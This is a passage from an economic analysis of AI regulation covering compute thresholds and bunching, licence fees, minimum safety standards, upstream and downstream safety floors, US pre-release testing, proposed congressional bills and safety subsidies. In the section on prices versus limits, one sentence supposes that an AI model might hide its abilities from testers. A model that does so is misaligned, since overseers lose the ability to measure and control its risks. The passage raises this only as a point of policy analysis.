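None of this makes either developer more careful. For a developer above the line, duties that only require paperwork leave safety spending unchanged, like the flat charge in the running example. The threshold determines which developers the law covers, so any pressure to take more care has to come from the duties themselves, such as a minimum standard of testing.

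The revenue test is a second notch. A company with $505 million of revenue and a profit of 20 cents on each extra dollar could turn away $5 million of sales, give up $1 million of profit and avoid duties that would cost $20 million the following year. Splitting into smaller companies would not work, because both states count affiliates' revenue. A fast-growing developer would have to turn away far more sales to stay under the threshold for long, so this notch probably matters most to companies that have stopped growing.

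The EU's notch is softer than the one in the example. A developer that crosses 10²⁵ operations has at most two weeks to notify the European Commission, but it can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The small developer in the example would cross the threshold if it thought its chance of winning this argument was better than 75%, ignoring what it spends before the decision. The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough, so a developer cannot be sure of avoiding them by staying below it.

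Another threshold applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes a provider in its own right if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It then has to document only what it changed, so crossing the threshold adds little cost.

### French firms and American cars

Many French labour laws begin at 50 employees, which makes France a good place to study the effects of a notch. At that size, for example, a firm must set up a works council and follow extra procedures before large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, so they could estimate how many firms of each size there would have been without the rules. There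 were more firms than estimated just below 50 employees and then a sharp drop, with more than twice as many firms at 49 employees as at 50.

They estimated from the shape of the bulge and the gap that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The total loss was 3.4% of GDP in their main case, where wages were slow to fall, and 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These figures leave out what workers gain from the rules.

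The 2.3% applies to every worker in a firm above the threshold, so French labour law also discourages hiring in firms with hundreds of employees. The $20 million of duties in the AI example has no such effect on the large developer. California's actual law has this effect to a small degree, because each new frontier model needs its own report, which makes each release slightly more expensive.

*Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) studied American fuel-economy rules, including a tax on inefficient cars. The tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 for one rated at 22.4. It then rises in steps to $7,700 for the least efficient cars. Sallee and Slemrod found more ratings just above the steps than just below them, whereas the numbers should have been about equal if carmakers had ignored the steps. They found similar bunching around the points where a rating rounds up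 to the next whole number on the label buyers see.

The car study suggests that bunching can satisfy a rule while doing little for its purpose. A carmaker has a strong reason to raise a car's fuel economy from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon, but gains nothing under the rule by raising it from 21.7 to 22.2, which saves more fuel. Similarly, an AI developer that trims a planned training run from 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁶ escapes the duties with almost the same model. It could choose the final amount precisely, because it can stop a run at any time.

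### Has anyone found bunching among AI models?

No study has yet shown that developers keep their models just below a compute threshold. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because bunching would be very hard to detect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ operations in April 2025, and two were above 10²⁶. France had thousands of firms around its threshold, but with so few AI models, three or four just below the line could easily be a coincidence.

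Outsiders also have to estimate the compute of many models. The research institute Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). The estimates contain errors too. If they can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations might appear anywhere from half to twice that amount. Errors of this size would fill most of the gap between 1 and 2.25 in the example, even if every developer had bunched.

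The leading American developers also have little reason to keep new models just below 10²⁶ operations. A safety framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, so the developer incurs most of the cost of writing it when its first model crosses the threshold. Keeping the next model below the threshold would save only the reports and risk assessments for that model.

Bunching is more plausible at the EU's threshold, where evaluation and risk assessment apply to each model and smaller companies train close to the limit. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. This shows that the two governments thought crossing the threshold was expensive, but not that any company had held back to avoid it. The EU's AI Office could check for bunching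 better than outside researchers can, because even below 10²⁵ operations, most providers of general-purpose models must keep records of the computing resources they used and hand them over on request.

### A fixed number drifts

The American government first used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. Training methods have improved since then. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, developers could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only about 6 × 10²⁴ by October 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold.

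This also limits what the notch achieves when it holds a developer back. The small developer in the example trains at 1 instead of 1.56. At the same rate of progress, it could match the capability of the 1.56 model about six months later while still training at 1.

Training compute is an even less reliable guide to capability because developers can improve a model after training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques such as fine-tuning can improve a model by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. They preferred to leave fine-tuning out of the count, partly because it usually took only about 1% as much compute as the main run. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so California's broader count now looks like the better choice. But none of the three laws counts the compute a model uses to answer a question, even though using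 more can also make the model more capable. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, considers this a major gap.

As models below a fixed threshold become more capable, more models also cross it. Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many. Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the ends of a 90% interval, while Epoch AI's come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

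| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The two forecasts are broadly compatible, but both rely on Epoch's list of notable models, so neither independently confirms the other. Epoch's median forecast for the start of 2027 is fifteen times the two models that Kumar and Manning counted in April 2025. Any count made now would depend heavily on compute estimates for models whose developers publish no figures.

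Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that an average of about three new models a month will pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations between April 2025 and the end of 2028. This can be roughly checked against Bertuzzi (2026), who wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. If that was right, models are passing it at least as fast as the median forecast implies.

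These are counts of models, and the number of companies with legal duties could be quite different. Some of the models are available only in China, and one developer may have made several of the others. Epoch counts a base model and its later versions as one model, but a regulator might treat some of those versions separately.

Drift gives regulators reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because models can now become equally dangerous with less compute. Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise it, including evidence that models just above it pose little risk, and the growing burden on smaller companies and the regulator. The choice depends on what the law is for. The threshold should fall as dangerous capabilities take less compute if the law is meant to catch every model that could help build a biological weapon, but it should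 rise with the largest training runs if the law is meant to watch the newest models because nobody yet knows what they can do.

### A cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a way to decide which models to examine more closely, but they do not think a threshold should normally determine which safeguards a model needs. Compute is easy to calculate and hard to reduce without making the model worse. A cloud provider can verify it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

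Suppose 1,000 new models appear in a year and a thorough evaluation costs $2 million. Evaluating all of them would cost $2 billion, while evaluating only the 20 above a compute threshold would cost $40 million. The threshold saves $1.96 billion, which is a good bargain unless evaluations would have caught models among the other 980 that go on to do at least that much harm.

Hooker thinks they might. Smaller models keep getting better. Hooker's example is Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But a small model trained on a great deal of data can use a lot of compute, so this is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks. Hooker also raises two objections that have no good answers yet: that nobody has justified 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting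 which abilities appear at which scale.

Hooker also objected that thresholds might have little practical effect, because in 2024 no released model had reached 10²⁶ operations and only a handful would have met the EU's test. That objection is weaker now. Epoch dates the first model above 10²⁶ to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, and the EU's threshold may now cover too many models.

The filter argument is convincing for duties that produce information, such as notifying a regulator or testing a model for dangerous abilities. If the threshold covers a model unnecessarily, the developer loses some money, and the test results can correct the mistake. The argument is much weaker for duties such as expensive safeguards for every model above the threshold. Heim and Koessler would allow such safeguards as a precaution if the developer could drop them once they proved unnecessary.

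### Moving lines and capability tests

A threshold that moves with the industry would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a fixed percentile of the models released that year, based on an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

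The drawback is that a developer's duties would depend on what its rivals do. Suppose the largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the line is a tenth of that, or 5 × 10²⁵. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is covered. If a rival then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the line rises to 5 × 10²⁶ and the 2 × 10²⁶ model is no longer covered, although it is as dangerous as before. Hooker's percentile has a different weakness, because releasing more small models widens its coverage. If the rule covers the top 5% of models and companies release 100 small ones on top of the usual 100, it covers ten models instead of five.

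A capability trigger would start the duties when a model passes a test of something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. This is closer to what the public cares about than the amount of training. A small developer can avoid the duties under a compute threshold only by training less. A capability trigger would also give it the better option of removing the dangerous knowledge from its model, which directly reduces the risk.

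But a developer could also stay under a capability trigger by testing badly. If duties costing $20 million depend on the result, the developer has a reason not to look hard for dangerous capabilities, as it can under liability, so someone else would have to run or check the tests. The result also comes only after the developer has trained at least part of the model, which is too late to trigger a duty to protect the model from theft during training. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest using compute first and capability tests afterwards.

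Existing laws already combine compute and capability thresholds to some extent. The EU starts with compute but lets the Commission add or remove models based on their capabilities. California requires large developers to include capability thresholds in their safety frameworks but lets them decide what those thresholds are.

Both governments can also update their thresholds. The Commission must amend the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify it. A fixed amount of compute meets those criteria better than a moving threshold or a capability test,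 so California seems more likely to change the number than to replace compute as the measure.

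## Licences: fees, approvals and minimum standards

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers, but not what they must do. One of the strictest options is to require a licence, so that a developer cannot release a model without the government's permission. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, before the federal government turned against such regulation. The mood changed again in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

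A licence can influence a developer through its fee, its approval standard, and the threat of losing it. The table shows the effects of the fee and the standard in the running example.

| Licence condition | Safety spending ($ million) | Accident risk | Developer's payoff ($ million) | Net social value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 5% | 215.3 | −234.7 |
| Flat fee of $100 million | 34.7 | 5% | 115.3 | −234.7 |
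| Flat fee of $250 million | Developer leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fee equal to expected external harm | 149.8 | 0.5% | 100.2 | 100.2 |
| Must spend at least $30 million on safety | 34.7 | 5% | 215.3 | −234.7 |
| Must spend at least $150 million on safety | 150.0 | 0.5% | 145.0 | 100.2 |

### Flat fees

The $100 million fee takes nearly half of the developer's payoff without making its model any safer. A $250 million fee would turn that payoff into a loss of $34.7 million, so the developer would leave the market. Society would be $234.7 million better off than if the developer had carried on at 5% risk, but it would give up the $100.2 million that the model would have been worth with proper care. No flat fee of any size can lead the developer to release the model with that care.

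The effect of a fee also depends on whether the developer pays it once or for each model. Suppose a developer could release the four models from the liability example, with gross profits of $300 million, $220 million, $170 million and $120 million. All four are profitable without a fee, and they remain so under a single $100 million company licence. If each model needs its own $100 million licence, the developer releases only the first two, and expected external harm falls by $900 million. The per-model fee is therefore a marginal incentive on the number of releases, but each model released still has a 5% risk.

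Flat fees favour large firms. A developer with the same risks as the one in the table but a gross profit of $150 million would earn $65.3 million without a fee, so a $100 million fee would drive it out while its larger rival stayed. Society is better off without this smaller developer, but the fee would also drive out a small developer whose model is safe. For example, a model that earns $60 million and has only a 0.01% chance of causing the $10 billion accident is worth $59 million to society. A risk-based fee would equal the model's expected external harm of $0.9 million, so its developer would stay.

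A large developer may gain from a flat fee if it picks up the customers of rivals that the fee drives out of the market. New York reduces this problem by charging its regulator's costs only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Fees that depend on risk

The fee that restores the social optimum is p(s) × $9 billion. It falls from $450 million for a developer that spends $34.7 million on safety to $45 million for one that spends $149.8 million. The regulator has to estimate each model's risk to set the fee, and different errors in that estimate have different effects.

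Suppose the regulator overestimates every risk by one percentage point. The fee is then $90 million too high at every level of care, so the developer still spends $149.8 million, but its payoff falls to $10.2 million. An error of two points would make the developer leave. If the regulator instead estimates every risk at half its true level, each improvement in safety lowers the fee by only half as much as it should. The developer then stays but spends only $119.9 million, and the risk is 0.9%. A regulator that cares mainly about safety should therefore worry more about how much the fee falls with each improvement than about whether the whole fee is slightly too high.

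American deposit insurance shows how slowly a regulator may move from flat fees to fees based on risk. Under the FDIC's 1993 rates, a bank with $10 billion of deposits could save at most $8 million by becoming safer. The law then barred the FDIC from charging most healthy banks while its insurance fund was full, so most banks paid nothing between 1996 and 2006. In 2007 the FDIC introduced rates from 5 to 43 cents per $100 of deposits. The same bank now owed a flat $5 million plus up to $38 million for risk, so it could save up to $38 million by becoming safer, almost five times the 1993 maximum.

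This history provides little evidence of how much the premiums changed banks' behaviour. The 1991 law that required risk-based premiums also required supervisors to step in when a bank's capital fell too low, so the fee and the minimum standard changed at about the same time. The steeper rates of 2007 took effect just before a financial crisis. The FDIC's reluctance to burden weak banks is more useful for AI, because a regulator would have the same worry if the developer with the riskiest model were also short of cash.

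### Minimum standards

A minimum standard, or floor, does not require putting a price on risk. In the running example, a floor of $30 million has no effect because the developer already spends $34.7 million. A floor of $150 million binds and reduces the developer's payoff by $70.3 million, but the licence is still worth having.

Once the developer meets a binding minimum standard, the licence gives it no reason to go further. Suppose its engineers find a $2 million precaution that would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%. This would save society $10 million but the developer only $1 million, so the developer would not take it. Under the risk-based fee, the precaution would also save the developer $9 million in fees, so the developer would take it.

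A floor also allows some models that do more harm than good. With the $150 million floor, a model with a gross profit of $170 million earns its developer $15 million, but society loses $29.8 million because the remaining risk falls on other people. Adding a flat fee of $45 million, roughly equal to the remaining external harm, would keep this model off the market. A flat fee is useful here because the floor already sets the level of care, so the fee only needs to influence the decision to release.

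The floor in the example is a required amount of spending, which is easy to check, but a developer could easily waste the money. If half of the $150 million went on work that improved the product without making it safer, the risk would be 2.2% instead of 0.5%. A regulator could instead set a maximum level of risk and let the developer find the cheapest way to meet it, but the regulator would then need to measure risk almost as well as it would for a fee.

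### When a firm limit is better than a price

A regulator choosing between a fee and a floor usually does not know exactly what care costs. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two under this uncertainty in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose the regulator can observe only how many weeks a developer spends testing a model. It can require a fixed number of weeks, or it can charge the developer a fixed amount for each week that it skips. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the price is

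σ²(c − b)/(2c²)

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of another week, *c* is how quickly that cost rises as testing continues, and *b* is how quickly the benefit of another week falls. The price is better if *c* is larger than *b*, and the fixed requirement is better if *b* is larger.

Suppose each week of testing costs $1 million more than the last, and the regulator expects the tenth week to cost $10 million and prevent $10 million of harm. Every week may turn out to cost $4 million more or $4 million less than expected. A ten-week requirement produces ten weeks of testing either way, but a price of $10 million a week produces six weeks if testing is expensive and fourteen if it is cheap.

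When testing is expensive, stopping at six weeks saves the developer $48 million. If the benefit of testing falls by $0.25 million a week, the four skipped weeks would have prevented $42 million of harm, so the price does better than the requirement by $6 million. If the benefit falls by $2 million a week, those four weeks would have prevented $56 million of harm, so the requirement does better by $8 million. The differences are the same when testing turns out to be cheap.

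A firm limit is therefore better when a small shortfall in care can do great damage. Protecting a model from theft may be such a case, because slightly weaker security could let a skilled thief take the whole model. A price suits work where each extra hour prevents about as much harm as the last, such as fixing minor errors in a chatbot's answers.

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect this comparison unless it is related to the uncertainty about cost. With AI the two might be related, because a model that hides its abilities could be both harder to test and more dangerous. Under a price, developers would then test least where testing is most valuable, which is another argument for a limit. The risk-based fee in the running example avoids Weitzman's problem because it charges more for each lost unit of care as the risk grows. But it works only if the regulator can measure risk and not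 just weeks.

### The threat of losing a licence

If a developer needs approval only once, the approval standard alone can't stop it from cutting back on safety afterwards. Suppose $50 million of the required $150 million pays for monitoring after release. Dropping the monitoring would save the developer $50 million and raise its own expected accident losses by only $8.6 million, but it would raise expected external harm by $77 million.

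Renewal and revocation give the developer a reason to keep monitoring. If an inspector would notice a lapse in monitoring a quarter of the time, and the developer would then lose its licence, it keeps monitoring as long as the licence is worth more than about $166 million.

The threat of losing a licence after an accident has a similar effect to a larger fine. If the licence is worth $2 billion in future profits, an accident costs the developer $3 billion instead of $1 billion. The developer therefore raises its safety spending from $34.7 million to $89.6 million, and the risk falls to 1.7%. This incentive doesn't require a minimum standard, and it rewards each further reduction in risk.

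A flat fee can weaken this threat. If the developer pays $100 million every year and investors expect a 10% return, the fee reduces the value of the licence by $1 billion. With only $1 billion of future profits left to protect, the developer spends $69.3 million on safety, and the risk is 2.5%. The annual fee does not affect the care that is worth taking for this year's benefits alone, but it gives the developer less reason to keep the licence for next year. A fee paid once at the start does not have this effect, because the developer cannot get the money back by being careless.

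The threat is weakest for a developer that expects to close soon, since it has few future profits to lose. It is also weak if the developer thinks the government will not carry it out. A regulator may hesitate to cut off hospitals, companies and public agencies that rely on a large developer's model. If the developer expects to lose its $2 billion licence after half of all accidents, its expected loss per accident is $1 billion, and its spending is again $69.3 million.

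### A weak floor that makes products less safe

Many AI products involve at least two companies, one that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe.

In their simplest model, an upstream developer brings the technology to a safety level β₀, and a downstream firm then raises it to β₁. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two share. Their payoffs are

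U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where *G* is the upstream developer, *D* is the downstream firm, δ is the upstream share of revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for each company. The squares mean that each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. If either company pulls out, both earn nothing.

Without regulation, the downstream firm adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁) of safety, however safe the model it receives is. If the upstream developer does less, the final product is less safe by the same amount, and the developer loses revenue. But under a floor, the downstream firm must make up any shortfall. The table applies the formulas with *r*, c₀ and c₁ all equal to 1 and revenue shared equally.

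| Floor on the downstream firm | Upstream safety | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |

With a floor of 0.40, the upstream developer stops spending on safety. It loses a little revenue but saves the whole cost of its safety work, because the downstream firm has to reach 0.40 anyway. The downstream firm does more safety work than before and earns much less, yet the product is less safe than the 0.50 it had reached without the floor. The floor would have had no effect if the upstream developer had kept up its effort.

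With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. A lower floor changes nothing, while a floor above 0.50 makes the product safer but eliminates almost all of the downstream firm's profit. If the upstream developer receives only 20% of the revenue, the harmful range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.50. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the floor is 0.49 and the companies can renegotiate how they split the revenue. The upstream developer ends up with 88% and cuts its safety work only slightly, so final safety falls by 2%.

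They prove that there is always some floor just below the unregulated level that backfires if the floor applies only to the downstream firm, costs have the squared form above, and neither company takes all the revenue. The effect also appears in simulations where companies choose performance as well as safety. In one example with three downstream firms, a floor made two of the three products less safe.

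The remedy is to regulate the upstream developer too. In the table's example, it is enough to require the developer to reach 0.25, the level it would choose without a downstream floor. Stricter floors on both companies can make both better off. If the upstream developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, each company's payoff rises from 0.188 to 0.25. Both gain because each wants the other to invest more, but without the floors neither could rely on the other's promise to do so.

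Laufer and colleagues suggest this could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that a large company can afford compliance costs that would keep smaller rivals out.

### Why another model finds no backfire

Tsoy's model, which compared per-token fees with subscriptions, also has an upstream provider and downstream firms, but in it a minimum safety standard for the firms never reduces the provider's safety investment. This is mainly because Tsoy assumes that each extra unit of safety work costs the firms the same amount, so they aim for a fixed total level of safety and do more safety work when the provider's AI model is less safe.

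Suppose this total is 100 units. The firms add 60 if the provider supplies 40, and 80 if it supplies 20. They fill the gap without any law, so a legal minimum of 90 gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the downstream firm fills the gap only when the law forces it to.

The provider bargains over the access fee after investing, so it can charge more for a model that saves the firms money on safety. If a floor forces the firms to do more, the provider invests at least as much as before. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, the companies agree on revenue shares before either invests, and the upstream developer gets nothing for reducing the downstream firm's costs. Tsoy attributes the different results to the earlier model's squared costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

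In Tsoy's model, a weak minimum standard for the provider can have no effect on safety. If the law makes the provider supply 70 units of safety work instead of 40, the firms cut their own from 60 to 30, and the total stays at 100. The provider's minimum has to exceed 100 before the product becomes any safer. A very strict minimum may lead the firms to stop using the provider's AI model or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy assumes that the regulator enforces every minimum perfectly.

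Neither paper tests its assumptions against real companies, so the choice between them depends on whether a downstream firm would fix an unsafe model without being told to. A travel agency probably would if its chatbot gave customers bad legal advice, because the customers would complain to the agency. It would have much less reason, and perhaps no ability, to remove the chatbot's knowledge of how to make pathogens. For such dangers, a regulator should not rely on downstream firms. A minimum safety standard for the upstream developer is the safer choice because it does not reduce safety in either paper's model.

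### American testing before release

The United States already has something close to a licence. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, describes a June executive order that asked developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

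The threat of a forced withdrawal creates a marginal incentive only if developers know how to make a withdrawal less likely. Suppose a withdrawal would cost a developer $200 million. If the chance of withdrawal is 20% whatever the developer does, the expected cost is $40 million, and the threat works like a flat fee. If careful testing would cut the chance to 5%, it is worth $30 million to the developer. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Developers that have dealt with officials may know what is expected, but newcomers would have to guess.

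Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since required frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Hiring an auditor costs every developer money, but it makes models safer only if the auditor has a reason to investigate thoroughly and the developer has a reason to act on the findings.

A testing requirement also depends on how many models the government can test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release under the proposal, and the requirement would lapse at a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

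Testing that can block a release has the same weakness if the agency checks only some models. Suppose the standard is the $150 million floor, and a developer that fails has to delay its release until it complies. Meeting the standard from the start reduces the developer's payoff by $70.3 million. If CAISI checks every model, the developer gains nothing by skimping, because it has to comply anyway and bears the cost of the delay too. If CAISI checks only half of them, the delay has to cost more than $70.3 million to deter skimping, and if it checks a quarter, the delay has to cost more than $211 million. For a model that earns $300 million a year, those costs equal delays of about three and eight months.

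### MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI

Hashim and colleagues explain that the three frontier AI proposals before Congress in December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and what a developer has to achieve.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
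|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

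The MONITOR Act comes closest to a traditional licence. It would give a developer a strong reason to meet the standard for approval but, on its own, no reason to exceed it. Most of the Act's effect would therefore depend on where the regulator set the standard and how well the independent organisations checked compliance.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on the threat of an emergency order. Under the July version, as described by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. Trahan has since revised the bill, adding in November a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

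A daily fine is a marginal incentive because it grows with each day that a developer defies an order. The model in the running example earns about $0.8 million a day, so a $10 million daily fine would be more than enough to make its developer comply. A developer earning $20 million a day from a model could pay the fine for a single violation and still keep $10 million a day. The July version also made wilful violations a crime, which would deter such a developer more than the fine.

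Putting the burden of proof on the Secretary protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it weakens the incentive to reduce dangers that are hard to prove. It may also discourage a developer from producing the evidence the Secretary would need. Independent organisations could supply some of that evidence through testing, provided the developer could not choose a lenient tester.

The SAFE AI Act would have the largest effect on how developers work. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, 2026) presents it as a minimum standard that states could exceed. A federal minimum would add nothing for a developer that already met a stricter state standard, but it would raise requirements in states with weaker rules or none. Because models would be tested before internal use, the Act would also cover accidents that happen before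 release, which an ordinary release licence would miss.

The discussion draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This could reward care above the minimum standard. In the running example, if the standard required $100 million of safety spending and victims could recover half of the external harm, the developer would spend $119.9 million. If the standard required $150 million, the same liability would not change the developer's safety spending, but the developer would have to pay for part of the remaining harm, which would discourage the least valuable releases.

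CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. Weitzman studied this kind of limit on quantity. It makes most sense if harm rises steeply once AI improves faster than people can check it, but least if the danger grows gradually and the cost of slowing down varies widely between companies. Nobody has measured how harm or the cost of slowing down changes with the pace of development.

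Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the Act's biggest problem, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, developers would face the Commerce Secretary's emergency power but not the new standards. If the final law exempted models already in use, the developer in the running example would also pay up to $70.3 million to finish before the deadline, because that is how much it would gain by escaping the $150 million floor.

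The government would also need enough evaluators to work inside every covered company. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach for now, but the advantage would shrink if many more companies crossed the threshold.

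## Subsidies for safety: paying for new effort or for what would be done anyway

Liability, licence fees and minimum standards leave the developer to pay for safety. A government can instead share the cost through grants, tax credits or its own purchasing. The table shows how several subsidies would affect the developer in the running example.

| Subsidy | Safety spending ($ million) | Accident risk | Cost to the state ($ million) | Part of that cost that buys no new effort ($ million) |
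|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| $10 million grant for spending at least $30 million | 34.7 | 5% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Half of the first $30 million | 34.7 | 5% | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Half of all safety costs | 69.3 | 2.5% | 34.7 | 17.3 |
| Half of spending above $34.7 million | 69.3 | 2.5% | 17.3 | 0 |

The grant doesn't change how much the developer spends on care, because the developer already spends more than $30 million. Paying half of the first $30 million doesn't change it either, because the developer still pays all of each additional dollar. Both subsidies go entirely to inframarginal spending, meaning spending that would have happened without them.

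If the state pays half of all safety costs, an extra dollar of safety spending costs the developer only 50 cents. The developer therefore doubles its spending, and the risk falls by half. Additionality, the share of subsidised activity that the subsidy caused, is 50%. If the state instead pays half of only the spending above the $34.7 million that the developer would have spent anyway, an extra dollar still costs the developer 50 cents, so the state gets the same safety at half the cost.

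The state would have to pay 90% of the cost to bring the developer to the social optimum of $149.8 million, because the developer bears only a tenth of the harm. At that rate, the developer would also gain from any "safety" project that is worth more than 10 cents to it per dollar spent, including work that mainly improves the product.

The cheaper subsidy works as intended only if the state knows the baseline, meaning what the developer would have spent anyway. If the state guesses $20 million, the developer still spends $69.3 million, but the state pays $7.3 million more than it would with the correct baseline. If the state guesses $55 million, the developer would have to spend another $20.3 million of its own money before receiving anything, so it ignores the subsidy and stays at $34.7 million. In this example, any guess above $50 million has that result.

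The developer has an incentive to say that it would have spent very little without the subsidy. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out in a 2009 report on research tax credits that policymakers cannot know what a company would have spent without the credit. They have to estimate it from something they can observe, such as past spending.

### How the 1981 research credit weakened itself

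Congress chose past spending when it created a tax credit for research in 1981. A company could take 25% of its research spending above its average for the previous three years off its tax bill. In symbols, if *R* is research spending, the credit in year *t* was

0.25 × [Rₜ − (Rₜ₋₁ + Rₜ₋₂ + Rₜ₋₃)/3].

Suppose a company spent an extra $1 million on research in one year. It received $250,000 more credit that year, but the extra spending raised its baseline by $333,333 in each of the next three years. That reduced its credit by $83,333 in each of those years, or $250,000 in total. The company gained only by receiving the money early, as with an interest-free loan from the government.

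At a discount rate of 10%, the effective rate was

0.25 × [1 − (1/3)(1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³)] = 0.25 × (1 − 0.829) = 0.043,

or 4.3 cents per extra dollar of research. If the developer in the running example received such a credit for safety work, it would spend about $2.2 million more. A 25% credit with no baseline would add $14.4 million.

This calculation assumes that the company owed enough tax to use the credit, spent more than its baseline in all four years, and expected the rules to last. Other companies faced very different incentives:

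- A company that expected the credit to end the next year had no future credits to lose, so it received the full 25 cents.
- A company that was below its baseline this year but expected to be above it for the next three lost 20.7 cents for each extra dollar.
- A company whose spending was more than double its three-year average came under a separate rule that set the baseline at half of current spending. It received 12.5 cents, with no later loss if it kept growing that fast.

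The rule for fast growers could matter for AI, because it would apply to a developer that doubled its safety budget every year. A developer with a steady budget would get the 4.3 cents.

### What evaluators found

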